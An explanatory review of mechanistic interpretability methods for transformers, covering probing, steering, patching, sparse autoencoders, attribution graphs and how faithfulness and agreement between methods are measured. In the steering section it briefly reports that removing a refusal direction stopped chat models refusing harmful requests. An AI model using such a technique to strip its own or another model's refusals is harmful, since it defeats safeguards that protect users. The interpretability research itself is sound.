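# Partial explanations of transformer computation: which behaviours, models and claims different interpretability methods agree on

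## What happens inside a transformer and the tools for reading it

Transformers are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer takes in text and outputs a score for every word or word-piece that might come next. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and nobody writes down the steps those numbers carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these steps by examining the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers have come close to this for very small models. For large ones, they have explanations of particular behaviours, each covering part of the computation.

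The prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" illustrates how the parts and the tools work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, studied it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The correct continuation is "Austin". A person would combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer alone doesn't make clear whether the model does the same, since it could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

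### From words to scores

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which for common English words are mostly whole words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the total. With h for the residual stream on entering a layer:

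h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

By the last layer, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. Much of the field's analysis depends on this, because a sum can be analysed term by term. The sum is not quite exact, since transformers also rescale the stream before each part uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows Elhage and colleagues in treating that rescaling as a constant multiplier for any fixed input.

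Attention heads move information between token positions. The model has to produce its answer at the last token, "in", and the starting vector for "in" holds nothing about Dallas. Each head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets:

wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d)

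update at position i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ M hⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one, and M is a matrix that training has fixed for that head. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head performs two separable operations. The queries and keys (the "QK circuit") determine which positions the head attends to, and M (the "OV circuit") determines what information it moves from them. A tool can explain one of these operations without explaining the other.

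Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. In the original design the computation is

FeedForward(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Every number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream, and when it responds it adds its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it. One could imagine a neuron that responds to Texan city names and adds a vector that makes Texas-related words more likely. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

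After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at "in" by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, which another softmax turns into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, so is the logit for "Austin", and a researcher can compute how much each head or neuron directly contributed to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation and the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer to see which tokens already have high logits. Both methods take little compute, but they miss indirect contributions. For example, a head that brings "Texas" to the last position, for a later layer to turn into "Austin", may add almost nothing to the "Austin" logit itself.

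### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious way to read a network is neuron by neuron, and neurons are natural units within a feed-forward layer because σ is applied to each one separately. The residual stream has no such units, because rotating it and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

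Early work found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to seemingly unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) describes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many attention heads are polysemantic too, and cites evidence that some representations spread over several layers.

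The usual explanation is superposition. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are active on any one input, the small overlaps cause little interference, so a network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. The limited size of the residual stream creates pressure to do this. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream through which they communicate by about a hundred to one.

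In toy networks with artificial data, superposition appears when the experimenter makes the features rare enough. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for real language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Cammarata also now argues that most neurons are legible.

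Researchers use the word "feature" for the unit that would replace the neuron, but they have no agreed definition of it. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal role related to that concept. In practice, most tools look for a direction in activation space and use the size of the activation along that direction to measure the strength of the concept. A "Texas" feature would be a direction along which the residual stream has a large component when Texas is relevant, and pushing the stream in that direction would make Texas-related outputs more likely. There is good evidence that some concepts work this way. The strong form of the "linear representation hypothesis" holds that all of them do, but there are counterexamples.

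A circuit is a subset of the model's components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a behaviour. Some circuits describe a capability and are evaluated on a whole dataset, such as many prompts about cities and capitals, while others describe the computation on a single prompt.

### Tools for testing an idea

Lindsey and colleagues sort the methods into supervised ones, which test a specific hypothesis, and unsupervised ones, which help generate hypotheses. The supervised methods are older and mostly simpler.

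Suppose a researcher suspects that the model represents the state of Texas at the token "Dallas". To build a probe, they run the model on a few thousand sentences that mention American cities, save the residual stream at the city's name in one layer, label each saved vector with the correct state, and fit a simple classifier, often a logistic regression. This gives an accuracy on held-out sentences and, for each state, a direction in activation space. Probing became popular in the mid-2010s. Much of the early work was on BERT, an older Google model, where probes detected parts of speech in earlier layers than semantic roles.

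Researchers who use probes assume that they have thought of the right property and that a simple classifier can find it. A probe may also be accurate because it learned the property itself during training. With enough examples, a classifier can learn which cities belong to which state from almost any vectors that tell the cities apart. One check is to refit the probe on scrambled labels and see how much it can still learn. Checks like this don't show whether the model uses the information, and Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation.

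Steering addresses the question of use. The researcher takes a direction u, from a probe or from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

h → h + αu

If the directions do what their labels suggest, subtracting a "Texas" direction at "Dallas" and adding a "California" one should move the answer from "Austin" towards "Sacramento". Ferrando and colleagues report that subtracting a sentiment direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment, and that removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests stopped chat models from refusing. The method assumes that one direction carries the effect and that the chosen α does not push the activations to values the model never produces on its own. Barez and colleagues caution that the direction found in the refusal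 result need not be the only or complete way the model represents the concept. The same caution applies to steering in general.

Ablation removes a component and measures how much worse the model does. In the Dallas prompt, a researcher might remove one attention head and record how far the logit for "Austin" falls relative to that for a wrong answer such as "Houston". To remove the head, the researcher can set its output to zero, add noise to the input, or substitute either an average over other prompts or the value from one other prompt. Zeros and noise can put the model into states that never occur on real text, in which case the drop is weak evidence of what the head normally does. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, so removing a head that normally matters may have little effect.

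Activation patching is a more controlled intervention that uses two prompts differing only in the detail of interest. The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns one with a single activation copied from the other. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying one feed-forward output from the "Paris is in" run into the "Rome is in" run changes the answer from "Italy" to "France". Repeating this for each component and position measures how far each one moves the prediction. The method assumes that the two prompts isolate the right difference.

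The copying can go in either direction, and the two directions test different things:

- In noising, the researcher copies an Oakland activation into the Dallas run and checks whether "Austin" suffers. This tests whether the answer depends on that activation.
- In denoising, the researcher copies a Dallas activation into the Oakland run and checks whether "Austin" appears. This tests whether that activation is enough to bring the answer back.

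Noising and denoising can give opposite results without either being wrong. If two heads both carry "Texas" to the last position and either is enough, noising one of them changes little, while denoising one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising one removes the answer, while denoising only one changes little. A variant called path patching changes only what one component passes to one other component, so researchers can test a connection in a circuit separately from the components it connects.

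An interchange intervention uses the same copying to test a proposed algorithm. One writes the algorithm down, here "find the state S that contains the city, then output the capital of S", and names the activation that is meant to hold S. The written algorithm makes a definite prediction: run it on Dallas, replace S with the value from Oakland, and it outputs "Sacramento". The researcher then makes the corresponding swap inside the model, over many pairs of cities, and counts how often the model's output matches. S may occupy only some of the directions in the activation, and for that case there is a version that swaps a subspace and leaves the rest alone:

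h(new) = h(Dallas) − P h(Dallas) + P h(Oakland)

P is the projection onto the subspace, which distributed alignment search finds by gradient descent. Of the methods in this group, interchange interventions come closest to testing the steps of a computation. They also require the most preparation, because a researcher must first guess the algorithm.

Patching gets expensive in large models, since every component needs its own run. Gradients give a cheap estimate. If L is the score of interest, such as the gap between the logits for "Austin" and "Sacramento", then for an activation a

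effect of patching ≈ (a(Oakland) − a(Dallas)) · ∂L/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the model. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly between the two activations, which is often false in a nonlinear network. Kramár and colleagues found two settings in which it misses components that real patching would find. Hanna and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations gave more faithful circuits, meaning that they preserved more of the model's behaviour when run without the rest of the model. Researchers can also run real patching on the highest-scoring components, which removes false positives but does not recover components the estimate missed.

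### Tools that supply the candidates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and no guess about what the model represents. The researcher collects activations z from one place in the model over a large body of text, and trains a second network to reproduce each of them through a wide middle layer in which few units are on at once:

f = ReLU(W(enc) z + b)

ẑ = W(dec) f + c

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖f‖₁

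The ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises many active units. The middle layer has more units than z has dimensions, so it may be able to separate concepts in superposition. For the token "Dallas", the output is a short list of active features with their strengths. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

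All this assumes that the model's concepts are directions, that few are active at a time, and that sparser descriptions are easier to understand. The last assumption is doubtful because, as the dictionary of features grows, broad features tend to split into narrower ones, and a narrow feature can take over some of a broad one's cases. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. The features found therefore depend on the researcher's choice of dictionary size, and also of training text, as well as on the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

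SAEs describe the model's state at one point, but not how the model computes the next state. A transcoder partly describes that computation, because it takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output, again through sparse features. Each feature has a direction that it responds to and a direction that it adds, much as a neuron does. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and every later one.

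The choice between single-layer and cross-layer transcoders affects the explanation. On a prompt about capitals and countries, Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features, all representing Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers.

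Attribution graphs combine transcoder features into a map of the computation on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build them as follows:

1. Replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features. The imitation is rough. With nothing else corrected, the best version for their 18-layer test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. For each prompt they therefore add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that restore the exact output but have no interpretation.
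2. Freeze attention. Each head keeps the weights wᵢⱼ that it had on this prompt, and the rescaling factors stay fixed too. Every direct route from one feature to another is now linear.
3. Compute influences. The influence of feature s on feature t is the activation of s times the total weight of all the linear routes from s to t. For each feature, the incoming influences add up to its input.
4. Prune. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that contribute most to the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

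Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting graph in the original model. For example, they reverse the sign of a group of features and compare the effects with those the graph predicts.

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B first activated "Texas" features and then features that promote saying "Austin". They also found shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the two-step and direct routes at the same time.

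Freezing attention limits what this method can explain. The graph can show that information from "Dallas" reached the last position, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some graphs useless. They describe a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is that attention heads find that word because it followed "Aunt" the first time. A graph also covers only its own prompt. Lindsey and colleagues liken graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not how it stores capitals in general.

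Verbalizers are language models that take in another model's activation and describe it in words. For example, a verbalizer might turn the activation at "in" into a sentence about the capital of Texas. Natural language autoencoders are a recent kind of verbalizer. Anyone who relies on these descriptions assumes that words can capture what the activation holds, and that the description comes from the activation rather than the verbalizer's own guesswork.

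### Full reverse-engineering and partial readings

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does and how the parts interact, and validate the descriptions. Doing this fully for a transformer would require a decomposition that covers the whole network and descriptions that explain why each head attends where it does. The descriptions would also have to cover inactive features, since a model may give an answer only because something has suppressed the features for declining to answer. For validation, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as being able to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals.

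Researchers have come closest to full reverse-engineering in toy models. Elhage and colleagues worked with transformers of at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. They could rewrite a one-layer model as a set of tables listing how likely one token is to follow another and how an earlier token changes those odds. They said at the time that fully reverse-engineering large models was a very long way off. The two best-known industrial teams have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms, now gives more weight to work that can help with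 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Researchers produce partial readings, which explain some of a model's internal computation, for a stated model and a stated set of inputs, and leave the rest undescribed. The Dallas graph, for example, explains part of what Gemma-2-2B computes on a single sentence. It leaves out how attention patterns are computed, what the error nodes contain, and everything that pruning removed. A probe for states would also be a partial reading. It would be based on thousands of sentences, but it would not describe how later layers use the information about the state.

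## What a partial explanation claims and how its coverage is measured

A partial explanation can be narrow in several respects at once, including the range of inputs it covers. The Dallas graph covers a single sentence, while a circuit usually covers a dataset, often of sentences generated from templates. The best-known circuit in GPT-2, for instance, covers sentences built from 15 templates, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary".

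A partial explanation may also cover only some of a model's components. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a test of arithmetic circuits that ablates only feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards, leaving every attention head and all neurons in earlier layers intact. A high score on this test is evidence about the later neurons, given that everything before them works normally.

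Coverage also depends on the size of the units in the explanation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first using whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks as units, then using single neurons. For each prompt they took the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect, and they defined the task's circuit as the units that recurred in at least half of the prompts. With heads and blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 89% of each prompt's own circuit. With neurons it covered 4%. But the coarse circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second way of estimating effects. The coarse circuits therefore mostly describe components that the model uses across tasks.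 The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, though they varied from prompt to prompt.

Finally, every measurement applies to a particular model at a particular stage of training, so a circuit found in GPT-2 is at most a hypothesis about another model. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through pretraining. The circuits for different prompts shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens of text, and the overlap declined after that.

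### Location, content and algorithm

Readings with the same scope can still assert different things. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher might make any of these claims:

- **Location claim:** the answer depends on the feed-forward layers at the token "Dallas".
- **Content claim:** the residual stream at "Dallas" represents Texas.
- **Algorithm claim:** the model works out which state contains the city, then looks up that state's capital.

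A researcher can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. The feed-forward layers at "Dallas" could matter whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step or links Dallas directly to Austin. The residual stream could also carry the information that Dallas is in Texas without any later layer using it. Researchers disagree about whether that would count as "representing" Texas, which is one reason content claims are hard to compare.

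### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the evidence for such claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the causal ladder. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. With h for an activation, y for the output and x₀ for one particular prompt, they correspond to these questions:

- Association: does h predict y? In symbols, is p(y | h) ≠ p(y)?
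- Intervention: does changing h change y? Is p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y), where "do" means that the researcher sets h to the value h̃?
- Counterfactual: what would y have been on x₀ if h had been h̃?

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this for association with a hypothetical probe that reads sentiment from a model's layer 12 with 92% accuracy on held-out text. This result would support the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not the claim that the model represents sentiment there. Real probes have found information that a model hardly used. They could read parts of speech from BERT with over 97% accuracy, but BERT's language modelling barely suffered when Elazar and colleagues removed the information such probes exploit.

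In the intervention example, the prompt is "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to". A researcher replaces the activation of one attention head, head 9.6, with its activation on a prompt in which the names are swapped. If the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary", the researcher can say that intervening on this head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. This does not show that head 9.6 is "the mechanism", since other heads may be able to produce the same effect, and the result may not hold on other prompts.

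Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A question on the counterfactual rung is what it would have output if layer 5 had held the value it takes for "The Colosseum is in". According to Joshi and colleagues, answering this requires inferring the hidden factors behind the observed run, setting the activation to its new value, and computing the output with those factors held fixed. They say that standard activation patching performs only the second step. Even a sound answer would apply only to this run and would not show that layer 5 encodes location.

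This top rung fits neural networks less well than the other rungs do. A researcher can rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation and read off the result, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's year with a different drug. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out what the model would have said if it had represented the tower as being in Rome, a researcher has to know which activations carry that information and what else should stay fixed.

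Less strict tests can support two of the three levels of claim. A probe can support a weak content claim, and patching or ablation can support a location claim. An algorithm claim needs a stricter test, such as interchange interventions.

### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They gave each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. Probing counted as association, and patching, ablation and steering counted as intervention. For wording, they went by the verbs and articles:

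| Rung | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Association | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of the claims that could be scored. Most of these were one level too strong, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". In 12.4% of all scored claims the gap was two levels, as when a paper says, based on a probe, that a model "encodes" something. The rate of overstatement was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain it.

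The exact percentage deserves little weight. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, with human oversight, and hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The rate falls to 47% without the 12 gaps that came only from a definite article or a conventional verb. Seven language models then recoded all the claims from identical instructions and produced rates from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42% this time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the seven scored 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. All seven agreed on the wording's rung for only 34% of claims.

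The scale also varies between the coding instructions and the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers. The instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as an associational claim. Interchange interventions count as interventional evidence in the instructions and as counterfactual evidence in the checklist. The study still shows that a reader can easily take interpretability papers to claim more than their methods establish. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it does not show that the papers' authors meant the stronger claim or that their findings are wrong.

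### Faithfulness and completeness

For circuits, researchers also put numbers on coverage. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give two common definitions. Both need a score m for the behaviour, averaged over a dataset. For prompts like the Dallas one, m could be the logit for the right capital minus the logit for a wrong one. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, M∖C for the model without the circuit, and ∅ for the model with every candidate unit ablated. Then

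faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What is left working | Score m |
|---|---|
| The full model | 4.0 |
| None of the candidate units | 1.0 |
| Only the circuit | 3.4 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.6 |

faithfulness = (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8

completeness = (1.6 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.2

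The circuit alone preserves 80% of the behaviour, and the rest of the model produces 20% of it on its own. A perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, for which a lower score is better.

Faithfulness and completeness are both needed because two groups of heads may each be able to do the task alone. Each group then scores well on faithfulness, and only a poor completeness score reveals the other. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports such a case in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One comparison set of heads preserved much of the model's accuracy when it was the only set left working, but removing it did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads were redundant, or that some of them had been interfering with the answer.

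Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally push against the answer, so it also isn't a percentage of the computation that someone has understood. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Papers also differ in which quantity they call faithfulness. The original study of GPT-2's name circuit divided the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting a baseline, which would turn the 0.8 above into 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), faithfulness is the divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit, so 0 is the best score.

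That paper also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. This check is useful but easy to pass. Li and Subramani's coarse circuits did more than random controls on most tasks, even though they were not specific to those tasks.

### How the choice of ablation moves the score

All these scores depend on what replaces an ablated activation. Suppose every prompt in a dataset has the form "The state containing [city] has its capital in". Replacing a head's output with its average over these prompts (mean ablation) removes what varies between them, such as the city, but keeps what they share, including any signal that a capital should come next. Replacing the output with zeros (zero ablation) removes both. To work under zero ablation, a circuit must therefore include the parts that produce the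 shared signal, which it can omit under mean ablation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices of this kind:

- how large the units are
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to use noising or denoising
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

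A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two measured coverage in the same way. The same work then retested GPT-2's name circuit, for which the original study had reported a score of 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Replacing ablated activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave a higher figure than dividing the circuit's average performance by the full model's.

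Results also varied widely around the average, and on many individual prompts the circuit matched the model poorly. The middle half of the results spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's score on a prompt is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly determines the task. They illustrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under ablation with activations from another input, which preserves it. The correct circuit therefore depends on the choice of ablation, even when the program is known.

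Some later studies check whether their results hold under a different method. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of fixed sets of attention heads both by removing them and by patching them in two directions.

A different problem is that an algorithm searching for the smallest circuit that scores well may find one that is unfaithful to the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers whose weights are mostly zero, and a pruning method that extracts small circuits from them. The paper concedes that these circuits are "by no means maximally faithful" but argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. A replication in the post *weight sparse circuits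 may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives reason to doubt this. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed a nonsense rule with over 95% accuracy. Under the rule, the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit for the real pronoun task was smaller, at about 10 nodes.

Another experiment in the post used sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. Many of the circuits that did well on these sentences failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender sentences, so it cannot have been relying on the circuits' shortcut. These experiments used zero ablation, and the post acknowledges that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits. The results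 still show that a circuit can score well while using a different algorithm from the original model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that varying the search settings also yields many different circuits for GPT-2's name task.

### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Attribution graphs need another measure, because their error nodes make them match the model's output exactly, however poor the features are. An error node has arrows going out and none coming in, so a researcher tracing an answer back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

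Their replacement score is the share of influence that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt through features alone. Their completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or prompt words, averaged with more weight on important nodes. Its ideal value is 1, unlike that of a circuit's completeness. In an invented chain of three steps where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

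For a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, from their 18-layer test model, the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output starts in error nodes. With single-layer transcoders, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers the scores further because pruned nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, the graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. Ameisen and colleagues do not score the paper's simplified diagrams, which are even smaller, because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

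The features also fit the larger model less well. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, even though the Haiku transcoder had three times as many features. On unusual text, the errors can hide everything of interest. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

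A replacement score can be high even if the features don't interact as the model's own parts do. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made matching changes in the original model and in the error-corrected copy behind the graph. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains.

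Arora and colleagues avoid reconstruction errors by building circuits from the model's own neurons, which don't have to be approximated. Someone still has to describe what each neuron responds to and does, and neither faithfulness nor replacement scores measure whether those descriptions are right.

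## When two methods count as agreeing

Two methods agree when they rest on different assumptions but give the same answer to the same question about the same behaviour. A list of important layers from patching, a probe's accuracy and an attribution graph can't be compared directly. Researchers first have to use each result to answer a common question, such as whether the model represents Texas at the token "Dallas".

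### What can match

Two explanations can match in some respects and differ in others:

| What matches | Typical measure | Level of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Components selected | Overlap between the two sets | Location |
| Behaviour under intervention | How well each circuit works on the prompts used to find the other | Location, and to some extent algorithm |
| Variable represented | How often swapping the variable between runs changes the output as predicted | Content |
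| Predictions on new inputs | Accuracy on prompts that neither method has used | Algorithm |

Most published comparisons use the overlap between sets of components or connections (edges). The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 40. Together they contain 160 different edges, so the overlap is 40 / 160 = 0.25. An overlap this low could have two explanations. The 40 shared edges might produce most of the behaviour, with the other 60 on each side being interchangeable, or the 60 might carry out different computations. A researcher can distinguish these cases by running each circuit on the other's prompts. If circuit A gets 90% of its own prompts right and 88% of B's, and B does about as well in reverse, each can perform the other's task. If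 A drops to 10% on B's prompts, it can't perform B's task.

Whether 0.25 is high also depends on the number of candidate edges. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges between heads and feed-forward blocks. Two random sets of 100 would share 0.3 edges on average, so sharing 40 would be far above chance. If there were only 250 candidate edges, two random sets would share 40 on average, so the same overlap would be no better than chance.

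Overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits can replace each other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentences in the name task. They found a circuit for each variant and tested 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The median overlap was 0.54 for the pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way, so it could not tell them apart. It was somewhat lower, at 0.45, for the pairs that failed in both directions. (The test counted any loss larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some of the one-way failures may be mild.)

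### Shared assumptions, data and metrics

Agreement is weak evidence if a mistake in one method would probably produce the same mistake in the other. This can happen in several ways:

- **A shared assumption.** Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both look for directions that are active on few inputs. If a model stores something in another form, both may miss it.
- **Shared data.** Two methods applied to the same sentence templates may both select a head that tracks a word's position in the template.
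- **A shared metric.** Many studies of the name task score components by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A component that raises both names equally scores zero, whichever method does the scoring.

An experiment by Rai and colleagues is a good example, although they designed it for another purpose. Their dataset mixed simple addition with entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, the two tasks have different circuits. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. But a search on the mixed dataset returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both.

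Real patching and two kinds of gradient estimate gave similar results because all three average each edge's score over the whole dataset and then return one circuit. None of them could have returned two, but someone who didn't know about the mixture could have taken the similar results as three methods agreeing on one mechanism.

A probe and an interchange intervention have less in common, because only the intervention depends on a proposed algorithm and on the model's output after a swap. If the two methods used different sentences and both indicate that the residual stream at "Dallas" holds the state (Texas), it is harder to think of one error that would explain both results.

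### One network, many explanations

Two methods can also disagree when neither is wrong by its own standards, because a network may have several valid explanations. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence fits more than one value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

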